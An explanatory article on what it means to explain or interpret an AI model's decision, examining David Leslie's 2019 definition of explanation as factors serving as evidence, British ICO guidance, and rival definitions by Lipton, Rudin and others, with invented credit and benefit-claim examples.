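# Defining interpretable AI: explanations that show which factors were evidence for a decision

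## What it means to explain a model's decision

Interpretable AI is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli et al., 2025) recounts that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its advice. Explaining a model's advice or decisions became harder once lenders, hospitals and courts began to use models too large for anyone to follow step by step. *Interpretability* broadly means how far a person can understand a model or its outcomes, but researchers dispute any more exact definition. David Leslie of Britain's Alan Turing Institute proposes in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for the public sector, that explaining a model's decision means showing how the factors that determined it can serve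 as evidence for the conclusion.

### A model that a person can read

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output, such as a score, a class or text. Each input variable is called a feature, and the output in a particular case is called the outcome. Engineers fit, or train, the model to data by adjusting the numbers inside the function until its outputs come close to the right answers in past cases.

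Suppose that a bank has fitted this (invented) score to the records of earlier borrowers:

score = 300 + 10 × income − 5 × debts − 40 × missed payments

Income and debts are in thousands of pounds. The bank lends to anyone who scores 500 or more. An applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has missed two payments. The score is 300 + 300 − 60 − 80 = 460, so the bank refuses the loan.

Anyone who can do arithmetic can follow this model. Leslie names three properties that make such a formula easy to read: it is linear, so £1,000 of income adds ten points whoever earns it; it is monotonic, so a rise in income never lowers the score; and it is small. But readers need some background to interpret the coefficients (the numbers that multiply the features). A £5,000 difference in income moves the score further than one missed payment does, even though the coefficient is 40 for missed payments and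 only 10 for income. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, count a linear model as transparent only if it has a reasonable number of features, and as explainable only to someone who knows what its coefficients mean.

One reason this way of reading breaks down is that a formula can have too many features. Leslie imagines the same kind of formula with ten thousand features. Every coefficient is as exact as before, but nobody can keep them all in mind. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a suggestion that people can understand only about seven rules at a time.

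The other reason is that features interact in a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of small functions, each layer feeding the next. A missed payment might lower one applicant's score by forty points, another's by five, and a third's not at all, depending on everything else in the file. So no single coefficient for missed payments appears anywhere in the network's parameters.

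### Four questions in one "why"

"Why did the bank refuse me?" can mean several things. *Explanation from Specification* (2020), which applies a theory from the philosophy of science to machine learning, points out that people ask "why" to request causes, a justification, a purpose or a motive, among other things. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, takes a similar distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A physicist explains why planets are spherical by describing how they became so, while an engineer explains why ball bearings are spherical by saying what the shape is for. The question about the refused loan has four meanings that need to be kept apart.

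One way to explain a model's decision is to show the computation that produced it. For the three-feature score, this takes one line: the sum is 460, which is below 500. A large network's computation can also be shown in full, but that helps almost nobody. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes Lucie, whose bank declines her mortgage because SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network, has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the 100,000 or so integers that encode her data, the ten layers of 128 neurons, the roughly 150,000 weighted connections, and the calculation that ends in 550. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. She still cannot tell whether her low income, her late card payments years ago, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter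 counted against her.

Lucie was trying to find out which inputs made the difference, and the answer depends on a comparison. According to Miller, people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. A typical successful applicant earns £32,000, owes £10,000, has missed no payments and scores 570. Missed payments account for 80 of the 110 points between this applicant and the refused one, income for 20 and debts for 10. A feature attribution is a breakdown of this kind, which gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to one outcome.

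A counterfactual explanation compares the applicant with the nearest version of themselves that the bank would have accepted. Any one of three changes would have been enough: one fewer missed payment, £4,000 more income or £8,000 less debt. In this comparison, income explains the decision as well as missed payments do, although it was a minor factor in the breakdown. Both explanations are correct, but Martens and colleagues warn that recipients may mistake this kind of variety for unreliability.

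Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The second question is about borrowers and repayment, so the formula alone cannot answer it. The −40 in the formula shows that a missed payment lowers the score. To learn whether it should, one needs repayment records, which can show, for instance, whether people who have missed two payments default more often than people who have missed none.

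Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, treats such a question as one about whether the function inside the machine matches a regularity outside it. The illustration is a well-known, probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. All the pictures of friendly tanks were taken on sunny days and all the pictures of enemy tanks on cloudy ones, so the network learned to sort them by weather. Clouds made the difference to its output, but outside those photographs they are not evidence that a tank is hostile. The gap is subtler in Lucie's case, because SmartCredit's programmers trained it to reproduce the scores that human assessors had given to earlier customers. Her 550 is therefore primarily a sign that an assessor would have given her a low score. How well it indicates that she would fail to repay depends on how good the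 assessors were. Leslie's definition concerns this third question but also includes the second, because it requires the evidence to come from the factors that determined the outcome.

**Was it right to act on the result?** Even if two missed payments do raise the risk of default, the bank may have set its cut-off too high, the payment record may be wrong, or the law may forbid the use of some feature. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two applicants who might receive the same refusal. One accepts that they would not have repaid the loan and wants to know what to change before applying again. The other maintains that they would have repaid it and wants the bank to reverse its decision. The second applicant needs grounds for saying that the bank was mistaken, which advice on raising their income doesn't provide.

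An answer to this fourth question does not have to describe the computation. Miller follows a usage in which a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how anyone reached it. For example, a loan officer who had never seen the formula could defend the refusal using the applicant's bank statements.

### The parts and kinds of an explanation

Philosophers call the thing explained the *explanandum* and the thing that explains it the *explanans*. The explanandum needs to be specified carefully, because a model's output may not be the final decision. The bank's model produced a score of 460, and the application was refused because that score was below the cut-off of 500. Working systems often have other components too, and Martens and colleagues mention business rules, blacklists and combinations of several models. If a blacklist had blocked the application,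 even an accurate explanation of the score would not explain the refusal.

A local explanation concerns one outcome, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across all its inputs. The two can differ even for the simple score. An applicant on £80,000 would pass even with debts of £60,000 and six missed payments, so income alone is enough to determine that result. For the refused applicant on £30,000, the result also depends on how much debts and missed payments lower the score. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) makes the same point with its own loan example, in which income may be enough to explain one applicant's result yet explain little about the model as a whole. Leslie advises public bodies to think "local-first" because they have to account for particular decisions to particular people.

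Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models can be read directly, such as the three-feature score or a small decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in a result. For other models, engineers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each through the opaque model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory, measures how the output changes when a feature is added to each possible combination of the others, then averages the changes. Fifteen features allow 32,768 combinations, so in practice programs approximate the average.

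LIME and SHAP both involve choices that the applicant never sees. Leslie notes that LIME's results can vary greatly with the size of the neighbourhood treated as "close". SHAP has to replace an absent feature with a value from someone else's record, which works badly when features depend on one another.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the outcome. Martens and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful explanation, one that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. If the refused applicant received such a letter, they might stay in a job for two years and find their score unchanged. The letter would still seem plausible, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list plausible but unfaithful explanations among the dangers of post-hoc methods.

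A faithful statement can also mislead. In another example from Martens and colleagues, the bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for less money. It doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. A model's grounds can also be bad even when the explanation is faithful. "Because of the clouds" is a faithful explanation of how the network sorted the tanks, but clouds are a poor reason for sorting them.

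A faithful post-hoc explanation may still teach its reader little about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) analyzes mathematically how much an explanation adds to what a user learns from the outcome alone. A user who knows the outcome in one case can narrow the model down to the set of functions that would have given that outcome, and an informative explanation narrows the set further. Common post-hoc explanations are uninformative when the user makes no assumptions about the model, or only weak ones. SHAP is informative if the user knows that the model is a shallow decision tree. The paper conjectures that useful local explanations are available for every case only when the model is already simple. That limit would be awkward for post-hoc methods, which exist to explain complicated models, though they may still inform users who know something about the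 model from other sources.

### Who is asking

Which of the four questions matters most depends on who is asking. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) both identify four audiences, with slightly different names. Zednik adopts an existing, more detailed scheme that separates the clerk who enters the data from the colleague who acts on the score, and adds the earlier borrowers whose records trained the model.

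The decision subject, here the applicant, is usually a layperson who wants to know which facts about them counted, what they could change, and whether they have grounds to object. A counterfactual is good for showing what they could change, but objecting may require other information. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. This information need not be an explanation in any ordinary sense. For example, the fact that the model was very uncertain about this applicant explains little, but it could still help overturn the refusal.

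The official who uses the system has to know what its output means and when to set it aside. In Zednik's example, an output of 0.794 is useless to an employee who does not know that it indicates a fairly high risk. The engineer needs the internal detail that Lucie found worthless, because an engineer can change how the system works. An auditor looks for patterns over many cases, such as a link between a foreign birthplace and a high risk score. A single refusal letter would be unlikely to reveal such a pattern. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore assign global explanations mainly to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers.

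These interests can conflict. An applicant benefits from learning exactly what income would have been enough, but telling them reveals a threshold that the bank may consider a trade secret.

### What depends on the definition

The definition of explanation determines which methods count as successful. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network and asks two teams to explain the refusals. If explaining means reporting which inputs moved the score, the first team can check its method by changing inputs and watching the output. The method may pass this test even if the network sorts applicants by something irrelevant, such as the weather. If explaining means showing evidence, the second team must also check the repayment records. Sokol and Flach define explainability by the understanding it produces, so they would have both teams test their explanations on people. Martens and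 colleagues complain that researchers often skip this choice of definition, instead picking a measure of a feature's importance and building an algorithm to compute it, while neglecting what the people involved were trying to achieve.

The definition also affects what an institution owes the people it decides about. If a record of the computation is enough, Lucie's bank did its duty when it showed her the network. If an explanation must give the inputs that made the difference, the bank has to name them. If it must give evidence, the bank also has to say how late payments in her early twenties bear on repaying a mortgage now, which gives her a claim she can dispute. If the bank had to show that the refusal was right, it would also have to justify the cut-off and its authority to apply it. Each of these duties requires the bank to have recorded the relevant facts, since, as *Record Sufficiency*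 (2026) observes, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded.

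## The 2019 definition: factors as evidence for a conclusion

In the section of the guide headed "Defining Interpretable AI", Leslie writes that explaining a model's decision should involve showing how the factors that determined it "can play the role of evidence in supporting the conclusion reached". The explanation should also make the rationale understandable to the people affected, as if it came from a "reasoning, evidence-using, and inference-making person".

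The wording is mostly cautious. An explanation "should involve" evidence, so it may contain other things too. The factors "can play the role of" evidence, which does not imply that the model weighed them as evidence, and "as if" indicates that no person did either. The word "determined" is stricter because it rules out arguments based on facts that had no effect on the model.

### From a definition of AI to a definition of explanation

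Leslie starts from a definition of AI as "the science of making computers do things" that require intelligence when humans do them. The definition comes from a companion guide, and Leslie names no author for it. Writers on AI usually credit Marvin Minsky, who used nearly the same words in 1968. Leslie then argues that things that require intelligence require "reasoning processes and cognitive functioning". An explanation of the result should therefore resemble an account of reasoning from evidence to a conclusion.

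The second step wrongly leaves out the qualification "when done by humans". A machine may not need reasoning to do a task that people do by reasoning. For example, a shopkeeper who suspects a coin studies its colour and edge, compares it with others in the till and concludes that it is a fake. A vending machine rejects the same coin because it weighs too little, without thinking about forgery.

Still, the coin's weight is evidence of forgery, and the machine's owner can explain the rejection by saying so. This works because forgeries often have the wrong weight, whether or not the machine reasons. The engineers chose to measure weight because they knew this. Nobody makes such a choice for every pattern in a trained model, and nobody chose the weather as a sign of enemy tanks. So the argument from intelligence gives no assurance that a model's factors are evidence, and somebody has to check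 them against the world.

The definition of AI also covers tasks that people do without drawing conclusions from evidence. Most people recognise a friend across the street at once but could not list the features they relied on. Leslie discusses a system that searches medical scans for signs of cancer that a trained radiologist cannot see. A hospital could cite as evidence that such patterns accompanied cancer in earlier scans, but it would be odd to present the result as if a radiologist had inferred it from the scan, since no radiologist could have seen the patterns.

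Leslie has a better argument, which does not assume that machines can reason. The guide describes AI systems as "neither intentional nor accountable", but they perform "surrogate cognitive functions", meaning that people use their results in place of human judgements. Someone who makes a judgement about another person has to give reasons when challenged, and that duty still applies when a machine takes over the work.

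Suppose a council caseworker decides which housing benefit claims to suspend on suspicion of overpayment. A tenant whose payments stop can ask the caseworker why. If the council replaces the caseworker with a model, the tenant needs an answer just as much, and the council must give it because a model cannot be responsible for doing so. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which is Britain's data protection regulator, and Leslie's institute, The Alan Turing Institute, set out this principle in their joint guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020). Where people would expect an explanation from a human, they should expect one from those accountable for the AI system.

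This argument covers fewer cases than the definition does. A replacement inherits only its predecessor's duties. An English jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and a mail sorter doesn't have to explain why a letter went into one sack rather than another. Leslie accepts that low-stakes systems need less effort to make them interpretable, but the definition applies to any model's "decision or behaviour".

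A duty to give reasons also doesn't settle which reasons are acceptable. The council could send the tenant a defence of the suspension written by a caseworker who had never seen the score. To prevent this, the duty must require the reasons that counted when the decision was made. People hold each other to that standard. A manager who dismisses someone for whistleblowing but cites poor timekeeping has done something wrong, even if the timekeeping really was poor. Leslie applies the same standard to models by requiring factors that "determined" the outcome.

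### Four levels of reasoning

Leslie observes that human reasoning happens at more than one level, and the guide matches a kind of explanation to each of four levels. To illustrate these, suppose the council's model adds up points: four if the tenant has not updated the claim for ten months, three if the tenant has changed employer at least twice in a year, and two if the tenant's hours vary from week to week. All three apply to this tenant, so the claim scores nine. The council suspends payment on any claim that scores eight or more until an officer has checked it.

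| Level of human reasoning | Matching explanation of a model | The tenant's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: the principles behind valid thinking | Formal: the operations that turn inputs into an output | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, which is above the cut-off of 8 |
| Semantics: how things work and what they mean | Technical: what each part of the model does in producing the output | The out-of-date record adds the most points |
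| Social understanding: practices, beliefs and intentions | Social: what the result means in everyday terms | The tenant does agency work, so employers and hours change often, and may not know that each change has to be reported |
| Moral justification: right and wrong | Moral: whether the outcome is justifiable | Whether the council may stop someone's rent money on these grounds |

The reasons for including all four levels are practical. People need to understand how a system works to make it safe and fair, they use it in a social world, and its results can harm them. None of these reasons depends on the machine itself reasoning at four levels, so the objection to the argument from intelligence does not apply to them.

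Human reasoning and explanation match least closely for logic. Principles of validity separate good inferences from bad ones, whereas a formal explanation shows only that a computer carried out fixed operations on its inputs. Leslie calls this the "mathematical glass box" and points out that it is available for every model, even a network with a hundred million parameters. It therefore cannot separate good inferences from bad ones, since a model that gave tenants points for their shoe size would be just as transparent in this sense.

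"Semantics" also has two senses here. For people, it includes understanding what things mean, but a semantic explanation of a model describes the job each part does in turning inputs into an output. A data scientist can learn that the out-of-date record adds the most points without knowing what such a record indicates about a tenant. Leslie places the difficulty of interpreting large models at this level. Solving it would show which factors determined the score, but whether those factors are evidence of an overpayment depends on how benefit claims and the agency work.

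The evidence definition therefore needs both the technical and the social levels. Leslie gives the example of a model that scores the risk to children in a family. A high score might be based on welfare records, mental health records and criminal history. A technical explanation could correctly name these records, but the social worker would still have to find out what they mean in this family's life before giving them any weight.

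The moral level goes beyond evidence. Leslie assigns it to justifiable AI, which means people can show that the system's outcomes and design process are ethically permissible, fair and worthy of public trust.

### Premises, a conclusion and a link

The guide becomes most concrete in its advice on delivering explanations to people. Leslie asks that each explanation present its results "as facts or evidence" and indicate which parts are premises, which are conclusions and what reasoning connects them. For the tenant's claim, with invented figures, the result might look like this:

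- Premises about the tenant: nobody has updated the claim for eleven months, the tenant has changed employer twice this year, and the tenant's hours vary.
- Premise about other claims: the council audited 500 earlier claims that scored nine and found that it had overpaid 190 of them, or 38%. It overpays 10% of claims overall.
- Conclusion: there is about a 38% chance that the council has overpaid this tenant.
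- Link: the claim resembles the audited ones in the respects that the model records, so the council expects an overpayment about as often as it found one in them.

A letter that gave only the points would have left out the premise about other claims, so nothing in it would have shown that the tenant's record is evidence.

The layout also gives the tenant several things to dispute. The tenant may have changed employer only once. The council may have audited mainly claims its officers already suspected, in which case 38% is probably too high. Or the tenant may accept all the premises but dispute their link to the conclusion, because this tenant differs from the others in a way the model does not record, such as having reported every change by telephone to an office that failed to enter it.

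The conclusion is weaker than the phrase "high-risk claim" suggests, since about 62 of every 100 such claims are in order. Leslie wants explanations to be "sound". In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion must be true whenever they are. No statistical argument about one person can meet that standard, and Leslie's other requirements take account of this. An explanation should include error bars, which for 500 audited claims would run from about 34% to 42%. It should also state the raw probability behind any graded score, because two people in the same grade may differ more than two people in different grades. Officials should receive a standard disclaimer that the results come from population-level data and do not refer to the person's actual circumstances.

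Even a complete argument of this kind does not justify the suspension. For that, the council needs a further premise, perhaps that a 38% chance of overpayment outweighs the harm to a tenant who cannot pay the rent, and the claims data cannot establish such a premise.

The demand for a link also has a loophole, because an explanation could label all its parts as Leslie asks and still omit whatever makes the factor evidence. The guide gives two examples of what might connect premises to a conclusion. One is an inference from a population, as in the tenant's case. The other is an inference from the importance that a proxy model, such as LIME's simple formula, assigns to features. Suppose that the council used a neural network, and that LIME ranked the out-of-date record as the most important feature. This supports the conclusion that the network gave a high score because of the record, but not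 the conclusion that the council overpaid the tenant.

### Factors that are "not causes"

In the same advice on delivery, Leslie writes that the factors behind a result "are not 'causes' of it" but "the evidentiary basis of its rational soundness". Taken literally, this conflicts with the definition. If the date of the last update helped to determine the tenant's score, a more recent date would have lowered the score, so the date was a cause of it. The methods Leslie recommends depend on such effects. Sensitivity analysis, which changes an input slightly and records the change in the output, would find nothing if the inputs had no influence, and neither would a search for counterfactuals.

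Leslie denies that the factors cause "the result or decision", and the result of the model is the score. Any overpayment happened before the model ran. The sentence therefore does not fit a reading as a warning about causes in the world outside the model, though many readers of statistics need that warning. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm but does not cause it. Similarly, frequent changes of employer might accompany overpayments only because people who often change jobs also tend to have irregular pay.

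It makes more sense to say that a factor can be both a cause and evidence. The out-of-date record helps cause the score, and it may also support the belief that the council has paid too much. Leslie introduces the passage by describing how the factors look "from the perspective of the interpretability of such an analysis", which suggests a change of viewpoint more than a theory that computers work without causes.

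But anyone explaining a decision has to consider what caused it. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued this about human action in 1963. Suppose a caseworker has good evidence of an overpayment but suspends the claim out of dislike for the tenant. The evidence is a reason for the suspension, and the caseworker is aware of it, but it is not why the caseworker acted. On Davidson's account, the evidence would explain the suspension only if it had caused the caseworker to suspend the claim.

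Philosophers still argue about this. The reading list in Leslie's guide includes a defence of a non-causal account by Carl Ginet, and *Explanation and Understanding* by Georg Henrik von Wright, who distinguished understanding actions from explaining them causally. However, such accounts usually rely on what the agent intended, and Leslie holds that AI systems have no intentions. For a model, only influence on the output seems able to distinguish the factors behind an outcome from other facts in the file that happen to support it.

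Leslie's wording also varies on how good a reason a factor has to be. At one point Leslie describes the factors as "nothing other than" reasons that support the model's conclusions, which would make the clouds in the tank photographs a reason for calling a tank hostile. A strict reading of the definition would instead exclude the clouds, because they cannot serve as evidence that a tank is hostile. Nobody could then explain that network's decisions, and people would lose their explanations just when a model had gone wrong.

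A more moderate reading fits the rest of the passage better. Leslie writes that the reasons behind a decision "make claims to validity" and remain open to criticism, whether or not we agree with the decision. On this reading, to explain the tank network is to set out the argument that its behaviour amounts to: this picture shows a cloudy sky, the cloudy pictures in the training data showed enemy tanks, and so this is an enemy tank. The explanation succeeds because it makes the argument clear enough for anyone to see what is wrong with it. The definition can therefore be used for bad models as well as good ones, but an explanation that meets it doesn't guarantee that the evidence is good.

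### Giving and asking for reasons

The idea that a reason is something put forward for others to challenge has a history in philosophy. In Leslie's account, explanation depends on a "shared human capacity to give and ask for reasons". This closely resembles "the game of giving and asking for reasons", a phrase that the American philosopher Robert Brandom made well known. Brandom was developing an idea from Wilfrid Sellars, who argued in 1956 that when we say someone knows something, we are crediting them with being able to justify what they say, not describing what is going on inside them.

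Brandom's example of a parrot shows why this matters for machines. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, as reliably as any person. In Brandom's view, the parrot has claimed nothing, because it doesn't know what follows from something being red or what would count against it. A person who calls something red takes on a commitment. Others may rely on the statement, and the speaker has to defend or withdraw it if someone objects.

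The council's model is like the parrot. It responds to certain records with a nine, perhaps very reliably, but it makes no claim that it has to defend. The council makes that claim when it suspends a payment because of the nine, and the council has to defend it. This agrees with Leslie's description of a model's results as "stand-ins for acts of speech and representation". It also largely explains how a machine's output could carry a duty to give reasons, since the duty belongs to the people who use the output to say something about the tenant.

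The connection with Sellars and Brandom is only a resemblance. Neither appears in the guide's reading lists on interpretable AI and responsible delivery. The list on responsible delivery includes two works by Jürgen Habermas, an essay by Charles Taylor on interpretation in the human sciences, and several papers on explanation as dialogue by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. The passage on causes cites nobody, but its vocabulary is close to that of Habermas. He holds that a speaker who asserts something implicitly claims that it is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that the speaker means it. A listener may challenge any of these claims, and only the better argument should count in the discussion that follows, regardless of who has more power.

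Leslie concludes from this that explanation is a dialogue in which officials and decision subjects each try to take the other's perspective, and that all affected people should have a hearing. Officials should be ready to answer questions about a decision. Public bodies should offer claimants and their advocates a basic explanation suited to the needs of the most disadvantaged, with more technical detail for those who want it. Even after a well-written letter, the tenant may reply that the agency changed the employer's name but the job stayed the same, and somebody at the council has to be able to decide how that affects the argument.

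Conditions in a benefits office are far from those that Habermas describes. The tenant needs the money this week, while the council can wait. The officer may have no access to the audit data and no power to lift the suspension. If a good objection cannot change the outcome, the two sides are not really exchanging reasons. Leslie's advice on training officials and explaining technical terms helps with understanding, but whether either side has the authority to act on what they have understood depends on how the council organises appeals.

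### The "rationale explanation" in British guidance

The 2020 guidance from the ICO and the Turing Institute included the evidence definition in advice for organisations in general. The guidance followed a government-commissioned review of the AI industry in 2017, which recommended that the two bodies develop a framework for explaining decisions made by AI. Leslie was already working with the ICO on this project, called ExplAIn, when the 2019 guide came out, and credits the project and two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry as inspirations for the guide. The similarity between the two texts is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside this group had adopted the definition.

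The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, a chapter of the guidance, describes six types of explanation. The "rationale explanation" gives the reasons for a decision, so that people can challenge it or change their behaviour to get a better result next time. The other five cover who is responsible, what data the organisation used, whether the decision was fair, how safe and accurate the system is, and what impact it has. For a rationale explanation, an organisation may need to show how the system behaved when it reached the decision and which features, interactions and parameters were most significant. It may also need to show how these can provide "supporting evidence for the decision reached".

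This improves on Leslie's passage about causes, because the ICO lists the system's behaviour and the evidence for the decision as separate things to show, so an organisation that can show only the first has not done enough. Its description of the evidence is less apt. It refers to the "technical components of the logic", but a parameter is not evidence about a tenant. The four points for an out-of-date record are the weight the model gives that record. The evidence of an overpayment, if there is any, is that nobody has updated the claim for eleven months.

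The ICO guidance keeps Leslie's levels of reasoning but changes them. An account of a particular outcome should cover the formal and technical rationales, a translation into everyday language, and how the statistical result applies to the individual. The formal part now means checking that the system meets its specification, which could reveal a fault, whereas Leslie's glass box exists for any model, faulty or not. The explanations of fairness, safety and impact cover most of the moral questions. Even so, the ICO describes the primary aim of explaining a decision as "justifying a particular result" to the person affected. This aim fits poorly with the freedom to challenge, because an organisation trying to justify its result has little incentive to present an argument that the tenant could easily defeat.

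ICO and The Alan Turing Institute state that the guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. The articles of data protection law that it quotes require "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with serious effects is fully automated, but they do not mention evidence. A non-binding recital, which helps to interpret the law, refers to an explanation of the decision. The call for supporting evidence is the guidance's own interpretation of what a useful explanation contains.

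After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, the ICO marked the web edition of ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* as "under review". The ICO's *Artificial intelligence* page still listed it in June 2026. In July the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, gave no date for a revised version, but it listed new guidance on automated decisions, then being drafted and due to be final in winter 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO tells organisations in the draft to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations" of algorithms. This advice is compatible with the evidence definition, provided that organisations do not simplify explanations by cutting the premise about other cases.

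The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026, as the law firm Burges Salmon reported in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). In *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising published on 13 November 2026, the ICO still described both the code and its work on automated decisions as forthcoming.

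## Rival definitions of interpretability and explanation

Most researchers who build or study models don't use Leslie's definitions, and they disagree about which word means what. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "explanation" for a description of the mechanism behind an output and "interpretation" for what the output means to the person who has to act on it. If a car's engine light comes on, the explanation is that fuel is flowing irregularly, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use the words almost the other way round. For them, interpretability concerns a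 model's structure, and explainability how that structure relates to what scientists know about the world. Miller treats the two words as synonyms. According to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), papers with one of these words in the title are sometimes about the other, and even specialists find the literature hard to follow.

Since the labels are so unreliable, it is easier to compare the definitions by what would count as success.

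### Understanding the cause

*Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017) defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Miller adopts this definition and regards explanation as one way to reach such understanding. Another way is to build models whose decisions are easy to understand in the first place.

Applying the definition requires an account of what a cause is. Miller favours one by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a set of facts caused an outcome if both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred had those facts been different, and the set contains nothing unnecessary. By this test, the refused applicant's missed payments, income and debts were each a cause, because changing any one of them would have been enough to get the loan. Biran and Cotton write of "the cause" of a decision, but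 their definition gives no way to choose among these three.

The definition also leaves out whether the cause was a good reason for the decision. Someone who learns that the network in the tank story reacted to clouds understands the cause of its decisions, so by this definition those decisions are highly interpretable. Biran and Cotton treat the quality of a decision separately, as justification. Leslie's definition partly covers that quality by requiring factors that can serve as evidence.

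### Terms that a human understands

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". The wording alone excludes little because it relies on "explain", and they admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive.

Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) object in *XAI Handbook* that many definitions in the field are circular, because they define explanation in terms of interpretation or understanding and leave those words undefined. They propose to start from undisputed facts, such as the values of a model's parameters. An explanation describes such facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to them. An interpretation gives the description a meaning, for instance that the red areas on a heat map are the ones that mattered.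 But their definition of explanation still uses the word "understand", so it is still circular, though less directly.

Doshi-Velez and Kim get around the problem with experiments. They think the best evidence comes from experts doing the real task. A study might test whether an explanation helps doctors make better diagnoses, and whether it helps as much as one written by a person. Such studies are expensive, so researchers can also give lay people simpler tasks. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what change would produce a different output. The cheapest option is to use a formal proxy for understandability, such as the number of features. This requires no volunteers, provided that earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy.

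These tasks can give opposite results for the same explanation. If the bank sends the refused applicant the letter about "employment stability", which its model ignores, many people may prefer this clear reason to a list of coefficients, but anyone who uses it to work out what would change the decision will get the answer wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave to future research the question of which simple tasks predict success in which real ones.

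The phrase "a human" in the definition also leaves unclear whose understanding counts. An explanation that is obvious to a credit analyst may mean nothing to the applicant.

### Being able to work out the output

Some researchers define interpretability as a person's ability to predict a model's output, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim use such prediction as one test among several. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person could take its inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Experimenters have no standard way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier experiment measured how far people's estimates of a linear model's output were from the true value.

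Lipton argues that simulatability is only one of several properties called interpretability. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training works, for example because they can prove that training always reaches the same solution. Post-hoc interpretability covers anything useful that people can learn from a model without seeing how it works, such as which past cases it treats as similar to the present one.

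A model can have some of these properties and lack others. A decision tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints. Nobody can take in such a tree as a whole, but each question may be easy to understand, such as Lipton's example of whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Any one patient also passes through only twenty of the questions. Conversely, a person can calculate the result of a short linear formula without understanding it, if engineers have combined and rescaled its features until nobody can say what they measure. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

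Even a parameter that looks meaningful can be misleading. Lipton points out that the coefficient for vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. People at high risk are often more likely to get vaccinated, so a model without those features can make vaccination appear to raise the risk of flu.

Researchers still use Lipton's three forms of transparency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by them, though it describes interpretability as ill-defined.

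Simulation is a strict test, but people can pass it without understanding much. A clerk with a calculator could follow a sheet of instructions and reproduce the applicant's score of 460 without knowing that one of the numbers on the sheet is a penalty for missed payments. The clerk would have simulated the model perfectly but couldn't tell the applicant why the bank refused.

### Building a readable model

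Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretability depends too much on the field to have a single definition. Usually, though, an interpretable model is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the field, for example that a missed payment never raises a credit score. For tabular data, the constraint is often sparsity, meaning the model uses few features.

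Rudin gives the example of three if-then rules that predict, from a person's age and number of past crimes, whether the police will arrest them again. The rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

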